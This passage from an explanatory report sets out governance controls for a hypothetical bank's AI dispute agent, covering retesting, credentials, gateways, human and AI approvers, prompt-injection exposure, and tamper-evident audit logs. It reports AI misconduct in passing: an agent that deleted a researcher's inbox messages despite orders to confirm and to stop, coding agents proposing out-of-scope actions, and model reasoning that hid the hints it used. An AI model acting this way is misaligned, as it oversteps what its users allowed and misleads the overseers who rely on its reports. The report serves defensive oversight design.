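The results apply only to the version the bank tested. Hsu and colleagues sort changes into those that void the earlier results, those that call for a partial retest and those that make no difference. The earlier results would normally be void if an agent gained a new kind of action with more serious consequences, lost an important control, or had a change of model that could alter its behaviour. The table adapts this approach to the dispute agent.

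| Change | Main danger | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Any behaviour may differ | All cases, repeated as before release; new injection attempts; a new sample graded by people |
| Instructions | Side effects on cases the edit was not about | Cases the edit concerns; all hostile and forbidden-action cases; a random sample of ordinary cases |
| New tool or wider permission | Harmful combinations with existing tools | A new risk tier first; then cases that use the tool, attempts to misuse it, and sequences that combine it with other tools |
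| Format of a tool's data | The agent misreads a field | Cases that use the tool, including some with faults |
| Data source | Outdated or hostile content | Cases whose answer depends on the source; injection tests if outsiders can add to it |
| AI grader | Scores move although the agent has not changed | Regrading of stored runs, compared with people's grades |

Changes to an agent's data sources are easy to overlook because the agent itself stays the same. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an agent that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. It kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it because an outdated policy remained among the documents it consulted. An internal audit found the problem, which attack testing had missed. The dispute agent could make the same kind of mistake if someone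 uploaded new refund rules and left the old ones in place. A useful test case would be a dispute that the old and new rules settle differently.

A new grader can be just as misleading. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6-Sol with GPT-6-Astra as the grader of 720 runs, the overall pass rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%, but the verdict changed on about 8% of runs. The bank could safely compare the two graders' totals but not their verdicts on individual cases. Changing the agent's model can also affect how well the existing grader works, because the new model may make kinds of mistakes the grader has not processed before. A new model version therefore calls for a new sample graded by people.

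The bank should run the same cases on the old and new versions of the agent to find out whether a change has made it worse, much as the 2011 guidance recommended for an adjusted scorecard. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the number of successes task by task, which can reveal changes that an average hides. Suppose the bank runs 200 disputes five times on each version. On the new version, 14 disputes succeed one time fewer than before, 4 succeed one time more, and the rest are unchanged. The average success rate falls only from 90% to 89%, and judging by the averages alone, that drop could easily be chance. But if the change had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. The validators should read those 14 disputes before approving the new version.

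If the supplier gives two weeks' notice before withdrawing the current model version, as a contract may require, the bank can repeat thousands of runs in that time only if the cases, the test systems and the checking code are ready. Grading by people will be the slowest part, so the bank should know in advance which employees will do it.

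## Permissions and human approval

Testing cannot rule out every harmful action, so the hypothetical bank also has to limit what the dispute agent can do in live use. The most dependable limits work even when nobody is watching the agent. Once these are in place, the bank can decide which remaining actions a person should approve.

### Limits that need no human attention

Each agent needs its own identity so the bank can give it separate permissions and tell its actions apart from an employee's. Many programs identify themselves with a key that lasts for months and works for anyone who copies it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the platform that runs the agent checks what the program is and where it is running, then issues a credential that expires within minutes. The agent presents this credential when it opens a connection. The bank should ignore any name the agent writes in the request,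 because the agent could write a false one.

Suppose an attacker steals a credential that lasts ten minutes. The dispute agent handles about 83 cases an hour, so even at the agent's normal pace, the attacker could open about 14 customers' files before the credential expires. If the bank ties each credential to a single case, the attacker can open only that case's file. In an emergency, the bank can also cancel credentials early.

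Tying credentials to cases is one way to apply least privilege. The dispute agent needs one customer's transactions at a time, so it should never have access to the whole card database.

The $500 limit caps each refund, but a fault could still cost the bank $1 million in a day. A $90,000 cap on the daily total would cut that loss by 91%. It would also leave room for busy days, since the 760 smaller refunds come to about $61,000 a day if they average $80. Once the agent reaches the cap, its remaining refunds go to staff.

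Software outside the model has to enforce all these limits. In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a gateway that is the only route from their agents to other systems. The gateway checks each request's format, the permissions of the user behind it, whose data the request affects and how risky it is. It also checks whether the request repeats an earlier one. The dispute agent needs this last check because it may try again and pay twice if the payment system doesn't reply.

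A developer could put the same checks inside the agent's own program, but Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the weakest arrangement. One fault can disable both the agent and its checks, and the team that builds the agent can loosen the checks when a deadline is close.

A gateway can also fail, so the bank has to decide in advance whether the agent then stops or continues without checks. If it stops, a three-hour failure leaves about 250 cases waiting. Staff can clear that backlog, but they may not be able to recover three hours of unchecked refunds, so stopping is the better default.

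### Why an instruction is not a limit

The bank can enforce a $500 refund limit with payment software that rejects larger amounts, which works even when the agent has misread its instructions or is following malicious instructions in a document. Writing "never refund more than $500" in the agent's instructions is less reliable. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but does not block it if the agent attempts it.

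*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

It is still worth stating in a request what an agent may and may not do. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files. The original requests left out rules such as whose files the agent could delete, and the agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. After the researchers added the rules, the agents proposed no such actions in 384 runs.

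By the 3/n rule, the failure rate after 384 clean runs could be as high as about 0.8%, or 16 of the bank's 2,000 daily cases. These tasks also contained no hostile text. The bank should therefore state the limit in the instructions to reduce the number of attempts to exceed it, and enforce it in software to block any that still occur.

### Rules on sequences of actions

To stop the dispute agent from emailing a customer's file to a merchant, the bank needs a rule that takes the agent's earlier steps into account. Kaptein and colleagues write such a rule as a function:

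π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, including its register entry. P is the list of steps the agent has taken so far in the run, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about other agents' work. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same inputs gets the same result.

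In practice, most rules return only 0 or 1. The software can keep a few facts up to date, such as whether a person has given approval and the sensitivity of the data read so far, instead of rereading the whole run before each step.

The simplest rule for the dispute agent would block every email to a merchant after the agent has opened the customer's file. This would prevent the leak but also block most legitimate emails, because the agent usually reads the file to find out what the customer is disputing. A more useful rule would also depend on the email's content and recipient.

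| Has the agent opened the file in this run? | Proposed email | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any text to the merchant in the disputed transaction | Send |
| Yes | A standard form with only the charge's date, amount and reference | Send |
| Yes | Any other text or attachment to that merchant | Hold for an employee |
| Yes or no | Anything to another address | Refuse |

Suppose the agent emails merchants in 600 cases a day and needs its own wording in 30 of them. At two minutes per email, approving all 600 would take 20 hours, and approving only those 30 would take one. The rule also provides some protection against prompt injection, because whether an email needs approval doesn't depend on why the agent wrote it.

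The rule has to apply to the data wherever it is copied, as well as to the original file. If an employee has copied the customer's balance into the case notes, the agent could disclose it without opening the file. Kaptein and colleagues handle this by giving data a sensitivity level. In one of their example rules, the score for an external message depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read in the run. A similar gap appears if the agent keeps its own notes between cases, because the notes remain while the record of what it has read starts again with each run.

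Rules that return probabilities can be hard to combine. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action breaks at least one rule as 1 − ∏(1 − π), where π is the probability each rule returns. This treats the rules as independent. If ten rules each return 10%, the combined figure is 65%, so the software might block an action that no single rule would have blocked. They recommend first running new rules without enforcing them, to see which actions the rules would have blocked. For a bank that is just starting, yes-or-no rules are easier to test and explain.

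The paper reports no experiments, and its authors have ties to a company that makes this kind of software. They acknowledge that an agent able to write and run its own code might bypass the checks. The dispute agent does not need to write or run code, so the bank should not give it that ability.

### Turning written policy into checks

Company policies are rarely precise enough for software to apply. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) shows how to translate them, using a hypothetical purchasing agent that compares quotes and drafts orders at a company with five written requirements.

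| Written requirement | How the company applies it |
|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive orders | Software checks the vendor's ID against a list before creating the order |
| Purchases above €5,000 require human approval | Software holds the order until an identified person approves it |
| The agent may access only the systems it needs for purchasing | The agent gets narrow credentials, and software checks each tool and action |
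| Supplier ranking should be fair, explainable and open to challenge | Staff review the ranking method, audit results and handle exceptions |
| Someone must be able to trace and replay every action that changes something | Software records each action, and reviewers can replay it later |

According to Koch, a requirement suits automatic enforcement when the company has to prevent the harm in advance, software can observe the relevant facts, and the rule is precise. The approved-vendor rule meets all three conditions. The fair ranking requirement doesn't, because people can reasonably disagree about what is fair, and a formula for fairness would probably be narrower than the requirement itself.

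For each check, Koch asks the company to record who is acting, the action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person responsible. The bank could apply this to a policy that staff must "treat customers fairly and protect their information". The requirement to protect information would become the email rule. To check fairness, employees would have to read a sample of the agent's refusals.

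Even precise rules can have loopholes. The purchasing agent could avoid the €5,000 threshold by splitting an €8,000 purchase into two orders of €4,000, so the software should add up recent orders to the same vendor. The dispute agent can issue only one refund per case, but a customer could file two disputes over the same $900 charge. The bank should also limit refunds per charge.

### Choosing what a person approves

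IMDA's framework for agents advises companies to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, particularly when the action is high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for that agent. A company needs to weigh harm and reversibility together, because it can correct even a large mistake the next day if the action is easy to undo. Unusual actions matter because the company designed its tests and limits around situations it had foreseen.

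| Dispute agent's action | Harm if wrong | Can the bank undo it? | Usual? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's transactions | Low | Nothing to undo | Yes | Allow |
| Refund up to $500 | Moderate | Not always | Yes | Allow within the daily cap |
| Refund above $500 | High | Not always | Yes | Ask a person |
| Refund to an account whose details changed this week | Moderate | Not always | No | Ask a person |
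| Send a merchant its own wording after opening the file | High | No | Sometimes | Ask a person |
| Open the file of a customer who is not part of the case | High | No | No | Refuse |

The bank refuses the last action outright because the agent never has a good reason to take it. Asking an employee would only create a chance that someone approves it by mistake.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) builds a similar order into software. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that requires review, which overrides one that allows the action. If no rule covers an action, a person reviews it. The system approved no forbidden action in 60,000 synthetic test cases. In 150 separate cases based on EU and Austrian rules, however, the rule-based systems were more cautious than the two people who judged the same cases. A bank that relies on such rules can expect them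 to refer many harmless actions to staff.

On 3 July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, and a group of financial firms published a white paper with similar aims, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Fintech News Singapore reports that it is meant for agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments or approving credit applications. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), it covers how firms authorise an agent's actions, when they bring in a person, and what they record at each decision. In one of its use cases, agents carry out routine treasury transactions within a mandate the firm has set in advance. The dispute agent has the same kind of mandate, which lets it pay up to $500 within a daily cap.

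SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out. A bank can adopt any part of it, but following it will not satisfy any particular rule.

### How much staff can review

The number of approvals determines how many reviewers the bank needs. The table assumes that each reviewer works seven hours a day.

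| What staff approve | Items a day | Minutes each | Hours a day | Reviewers | What takes effect without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 30,000 | 1 | 500 | 71 | Nothing |
| Every refund | 800 | 3 | 40 | 6 | Refusals, emails and changes to cases |
| Refunds above $500 | 40 | 5 | 3.3 | Half of one | All of those, plus 760 smaller refunds |

Approving every tool call takes 15 minutes per case, which may be as long as an employee would need to settle the dispute without the agent. The reviewer could also miss the leaked file, because they see only one call at a time.

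If staff must approve each refund, they see the cases in which the bank might pay too much but none of the 1,200 in which it pays nothing. No one would notice that the agent had refused a valid claim unless the customer complained.

If people approve only the refunds above $500, 760 a day go out without review. If 2% of those are wrong and the average refund is $80, the bank loses about $1,200 a day. Reviewing them would take 38 hours of work a day, so even perfect reviewers would save only about $32 an hour. The bank would do better to check a random sample afterwards. That calculation changes if fraudsters learn the threshold and start filing claims for $490, so the bank should watch for a cluster of refunds just below $500.

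Including the 30 emails that the sequence rule holds, the third option takes a little over four hours a day, which one employee can manage with a deputy. Neither check would catch a wrong refusal, so the bank would also have to sample refusals.

### Watching instead of approving

A human in the loop must approve an action before the agent takes it, while a human on the loop watches the agent act and can step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising agents as they work, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch their errors. But the dispute agent makes about 21 tool calls a minute, too many for anyone to follow. Supervision becomes more practical if the bank holds each refund for two hours, so that an employee can cancel any that look wrong before the money leaves.

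As users of coding agents gain experience, they tend to shift from approving each action to watching the agent work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

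Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, not neglect. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, and the study did not measure how many harmful actions they stopped. Mistakes in code are also often easy to undo. Only 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible, whereas refunds alone make up 2.7% of the dispute agent's calls.

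### Letting an AI model approve routine actions

A company can also have a separate AI model allow or block each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Actions that can't change anything skip review. A fast filter examines the rest and blocks when in doubt, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

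The approver reads the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. It doesn't read the results of tool calls either, because they could contain a prompt injection.

In Anthropic's early tests, the approver wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block 120 of the dispute agent's calls each day. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

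Yang and colleagues found much higher error rates when requests did not state the limits. The approvers in three coding products let through 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of permitted ones. Stronger models did not reliably reduce these errors. For one product, the number of out-of-scope actions let through fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block.

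Most of the out-of-scope actions broke rules that were not in the request or the tool results, so the approvers could not apply them. When the researchers added the rules, the products' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The samples were small, with 24 to 84 out-of-scope actions per product, but the improvement was large for all three products.

The bank should therefore give its written limits to an AI approver and use the approver for judgements that ordinary software can't make. For example, it could check whether an email that the agent worded itself mentions other card payments. Checking the $500 limit takes no judgement, so that limit should stay in the payment software.

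AI review also costs money and takes time, which is a reason to reserve it for riskier work. Pan and Hou send 55% of tasks on their business platform through a lighter set of checks with no AI reviewer. They report that varying the checks this way cut computing costs by 58%, compared with running every check on every task, without reducing safety.

### How people approve in practice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. To measure attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the AI approver blocked 89%.

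The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the AI approver missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with the AI approver alone to 89.6%.

Anthropic conducted this study of its own product, and the testers had no systems of their own at risk. A bank employee who is accountable for a refund might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

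The software developer Simon Willison accepts that the AI approver is better than constant permission prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models with the approver on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the test provides little evidence of how much the approver helps. OpenAI's equivalent cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to about 6%.

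Yan tested approval methods with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an AI approver, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

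The group with standing rules did worst, letting through about 60% of the seven unwanted actions, compared with about 40% for people who reviewed each action and 46% for the AI approver. The people who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved most of the unwanted actions when prompted. The bank should avoid this by deciding in advance what the agent may never do.

Human review can also decline across a whole company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Proposed code changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

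The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that the company lost little by reviewing less, although He and colleagues caution that reversals don't capture every defect or incident. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in public AI code projects, where people typically reviewed AI-written changes 8 percentage points less often than other changes. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap.

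Even diligent reviewers can miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that had introduced hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

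The best-known case against relying on human oversight is a 2022 paper by Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms. He reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, so the policies make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame from those who chose it to the employee who approved its output. At the bank, this would be the employee who clicks "approve" on 40 refunds a day.

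Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust it, and override or stop it. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one probably would not cover the dispute agent. Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a reviewer would comply with the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose.

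Defenders of human approval reply that companies can design it better by asking for fewer approvals, giving reviewers better information, treating silence as a refusal, and planting errors to measure how closely reviewers are paying attention. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

Asking for approval less often probably helps, but it is not enough. Anthropic's testers did worse as the prompts accumulated, but even early in a session they caught only 17%. In Yan's study, the group with standing rules saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything, yet let more unwanted actions through.

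The case for giving reviewers better information is mostly indirect. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* lacked the right evidence, so a reviewer at the bank should see the delivery record and the customer's claim, not just the agent's summary. Anthropic's AI approver performed better without the agent's explanations, and people might too, but the approver was a model. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses artificial tasks, which makes it hard to predict what would work in a bank.

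Refusal by default needs no such evidence, because it works even if no reviewer responds. The bank only has to define refusal carefully. If nobody answers a request to approve a $900 refund, the software should withhold the payment and move the case to the staff queue. It should not reject the customer's claim, because the legal deadline for resolving the dispute still applies.

Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, but the experiment did not test whether planted errors make reviewers more careful. The bank could add two false refund requests to the 40 real ones each day, which would take an extra ten minutes a day, and make sure the software never pays them. After 20 days, a reviewer who had caught 34 of the 40 planted errors would have a measured catch rate of 85%, with a plausible range of about 70% to 94%.

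The reviewer's catch rate makes a large difference. If 2% of the refunds above $500 that the agent proposes are wrong, that is about 290 a year. A reviewer who catches 85% of them lets through about 44, while one who does no better than Anthropic's testers lets through about 250.

Green proposes that an agency should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. The bank can do the same with its planted errors. If employees catch few of them, the bank could have employees decide the 40 large disputes themselves before they see the agent's answer. At 15 minutes each, this would take ten hours a day instead of 3.3, but employees would be judging each dispute rather than just confirming the agent's answer.

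## Logging what systems and agents do

An employee at the hypothetical bank decides 40 refunds a day, and the dispute agent issues the other 760 by itself. If one of the agent's refunds is wrong, the bank can find out why only if its systems recorded what happened during the run.

The scorecard's log holds each applicant's inputs, the score, the model version and the time. This is enough because anyone with the inputs and the formula can recalculate the score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that an agent's records have to let someone reconstruct a whole chain of decisions and actions.

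*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a reference model for controlling AI in companies, lists most of the fields in the table below. For approvals, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a similar list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

| What an investigator needs to know | In a log like the scorecard's? | Fields for the agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | No | The person or system that started the run, and the case number |
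| Which agent acted? | Only the model version | The agent's identity, and the versions of its model, instructions and tools |
| What did it read? | Only the first inputs | Each source, its version, and whether the agent was entitled to read it |
| What did it do? | Only the final result | Every tool call, with its details and result |
| Under whose authority? | No | The agent's credential, and the rule that allowed each call, with its version |
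| Who approved it? | No | The approver, the time, the decision and exactly what the approver saw |
| What changed? | No | The effect, recorded by the system where it happened |

Logs can easily omit the details of each call. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the minimum fields in one draft internet standard include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. If the bank's log recorded only that the agent had sent an email, nobody could tell whether a customer's file went to a merchant.

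The drafting assistant needs a shorter log because an employee reads each letter. The bank should keep both the draft and the letter the employee sent, since the differences show what the employee had to correct.

### One dispute from complaint to refund

The invented log below covers a dispute over an $84 charge on 14 September. It leaves out 12 of the agent's 15 tool calls.

| Record | Time | Written by | Event | Follows |
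|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Case system | Customer opens case 4471: "parcel never came" | – |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Agent platform | Dispute agent, version 4.2, starts with a credential for case 4471 only | 1 |
| 3 | 09:14:11 | Gateway | Agent reads the courier's record: delivered 9 September, no signature | 2 |
| 4 | 09:14:16 | Gateway | Agent reads the refund rules, version 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 09:14:27 | Gateway | Agent requests an $84 refund; the limits, version 12, allow it without approval | 3, 4 |
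| 6 | 09:14:28 | Payment system | Bank pays $84 to the customer's card | 5 |

On 28 September, the merchant sends a photo of the courier handing the parcel to the customer. The refund was wrong, and an investigator works backwards from it. The payment in record 6 matches the request in record 5, so the payment system worked. The refund was under $500 and was the first for this charge, so the limits worked too. The courier's record was for the right parcel.

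That leaves the refund rules. The bank had replaced version 7 with version 8 on 1 September. Version 7 let the agent refund the customer at once when a parcel arrived without a signature, but version 8 requires it to ask the merchant for proof. Someone had left version 7 among the agent's documents.

The investigator can now search the about 56,000 cases the agent has handled since the rules changed and find every other run in which it read version 7. The bank needs to check those cases again. If record 4 had listed only "refund rules", without the version number, the investigator might have blamed the model.

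### Running the case again

The investigator can test this explanation by repeating the case. The rule checks are the easiest part to repeat. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues designed their software to recheck an old request against the policy version in force at the time and reach the same decision. They keep language models out of these checks so that the result never varies.

The agent may act differently the second time. The model's output varies randomly, the supplier may have withdrawn the version the bank was using, and the courier may have updated its record. The bank can keep changes to the courier's record from affecting the rerun by storing the result of each tool call and giving the agent those results instead of live data.

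Repeating the case many times also helps. If the agent refunds the customer at once in 18 of 20 reruns with version 7 of the rules, but in only 1 of 20 with version 8, then version 7 makes the wrong refund much more likely. The reruns still cannot prove what caused the original refund.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can mislead an investigator looking for the cause of an action. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions that contained hints to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning included the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but the bank cannot confirm that for a single refund, and some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning. If the agent wrote that the rules allowed an immediate refund, the investigator should treat this as a reason to look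 at record 4, not as proof of the cause.

### Who writes the records

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) classes a record as self-report if an agent can later rewrite it, however detailed the record is. Four systems other than the agent write the records in the log of case 4471.

Zhao uses a hypothetical example to show why this matters. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log records that a user confirmed an email to a press address, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery. But the permissions server has no record of an approval for that recipient and attachment. The firm's policy requires such an approval, so if the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim.

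Zhao recommends deciding which records would settle a claim before reading any of them. The bank might claim that an employee approves every refund above $500. To check this for a 30-day month, an auditor would compare about 1,200 payments in the payment system with the approvals recorded in a separate system. Each approval would have to name the case, the amount and the account. A single payment without a matching approval would disprove the claim. If the approval system had lost an hour of records, the auditor couldn't draw a conclusion about payments made in that hour. Even a perfect match would not show that the employee understood what they were approving.

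### Showing that nobody changed a record

An employee who left the old rules in place might want to change "version 7" to "version 8" in record 4. The bank can make such edits visible by linking the records in a hash chain:

h<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ R<sub>i</sub>)

R<sub>i</sub> is the new record, h<sub>i−1</sub> is the hash of the previous one, and ‖ joins the two. SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If the employee edits record 4, its hash no longer matches the stored one. Replacing the stored hash wouldn't hide the edit, because the software used the original to calculate the hash of record 5. The employee would have to recalculate every hash from record 4 onwards.

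Someone with full control of the log could do that, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge. The bank therefore has to sign the records with a key that person cannot use, or keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere they cannot reach. If it sends the latest hash to an outside party every hour, nobody can secretly rewrite more than the last hour of records, which is about 1,250 tool calls.

A hash chain does not show that a record was true when a system wrote it. If the courier had scanned the wrong parcel, the chain would preserve the error.

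A hash chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, because if the newest records disappear, the hashes of the remaining ones still match. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this on software that decides whether an agent may make each tool call. In one setup, the database reported decisions as stored before writing them to disk. Across five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that the software had already sent out, and every chain still passed its check. Shaw illustrates the danger with an agent that issues a $450 refund and leaves no record of who allowed it.

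The safer setup writes each decision to disk before telling the agent it may act, and withholds permission if the write fails. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision the software returned was in the log.

This protection slows the system down. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and on Shaw's laptop a single chain could handle about 58 decisions a second. The dispute agent makes a call only about every three seconds, so the delay would hardly matter to the bank. The bigger problem is that the agent has to stop whenever the log is unavailable, just as it does when the gateway fails.

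The safer setup can also produce records of actions that never happened. In Shaw's tests, 3.6% of decisions arrived after the requesting program had timed out. Record 5 therefore proves only that the gateway allowed the $84 refund, and the bank needs record 6 to confirm that it paid. Comparing the gateway's records with the payment system's every night would reveal unlogged payments and approved refunds that never reached a customer.

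### Common formats

The bank's case system, gateway and payment system probably come from different suppliers, so an investigator may first have to work out which records belong together. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit, the span, records when one operation started and ended and links it to the operation that caused it. This link is much like the "Follows" column in the log of case 4471.

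OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to model calls, agent steps and tool calls, but they are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents. Version 1.37 had renamed the field for a model's supplier, so a search that uses the old name misses newer records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises makers of existing tools not to switch to newer versions by default, so two of the bank's systems could use different names at the same time.

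The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. The bank can use them now if it records which version each system follows.

The bank also has to check its logging settings. Engineers often keep only a sample of spans, which is enough to find slow software but no help with case 4471 if the sample leaves it out. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required tools that capture prompts and responses to let users turn capture off, partly for privacy and partly because of the volume of data. If someone has turned it off, the bank will not have the text when it needs it.

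The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting a standard on what to log and when. The European edition of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), sorts the events that should trigger a record into three groups: ordinary operation, such as errors and user requests; automated monitoring, such as signs of an attack; and human oversight. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. The bank, for example, might not think to record the version of its refund rules until an old version caused a mistake.

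In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final-draft stage and that a companion European standard had gone out for comment. In October, Zhao described the guidance on logging as still being drafted. The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), builds on the international one and links it to the EU AI Act. Once the EU formally cites such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding duties in the Act. Until then, the drafts are useful mainly as checklists.

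### How long to keep the records

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. If the bank lent to people in the EU, these duties would probably apply to its scorecard from December 2027, but not to its dispute agent.

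*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that Article 12 of the Act lists minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification. Financial record-keeping rules do not fill the gap, because lawmakers did not design them for tracing what caused a decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still contain too little for effective human oversight.

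Other rules may require the bank to keep records for longer. US rules on card payments generally require evidence of compliance for two years. Securities brokers that keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that neither the brokers' rule nor the AI Act settles whether an agent's prompts, retrieved documents and reasoning count as records.

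The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it, but sets no fixed time limit. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Storage space is a minor concern. At 8 KB per tool call, the dispute agent's 30,000 daily calls take up 240 MB a day, or about 88 GB a year. If the bank instead stores the model's full input at every call, and each call adds 8 KB to that input, the records for a 15-call case take up 960 KB rather than 120 KB, and the daily total rises to about 1.9 GB. That is still cheap to store, but the bank might hold up to 15 copies of a customer's file for a single dispute, and would have to protect and eventually delete them all. It should store each document once and have the records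 refer to it.

The bank can ease the conflict by keeping two kinds of record for different periods. It could keep case numbers, versions, amounts and decisions for two years, and delete customers' messages and documents after six months unless a case is still in dispute. After deleting them, it could still show that the agent had read version 7 of the rules, but it could no longer rerun the case.

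The chained record should contain only the document's hash, with the document stored elsewhere, so that deleting the document doesn't break the hash chain. Someone could still recover a deleted card number, or another short item, from its hash by hashing every possible number until one matched. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to the item before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the item.

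### Reading the log

ISO/IEC 24970 notes that the value of logs depends on whether a company has the people and tools to interpret them and act. The bank's log contained the cause of the wrong refund from the moment the agent read the old rules. But nobody looked until the merchant sent its photo two weeks later, and by then the agent had been using the wrong version for four weeks. If software had checked every night whether the versions the agent read were still in force, the bank could have removed the old rules on 2 September.

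## Monitoring in daily use

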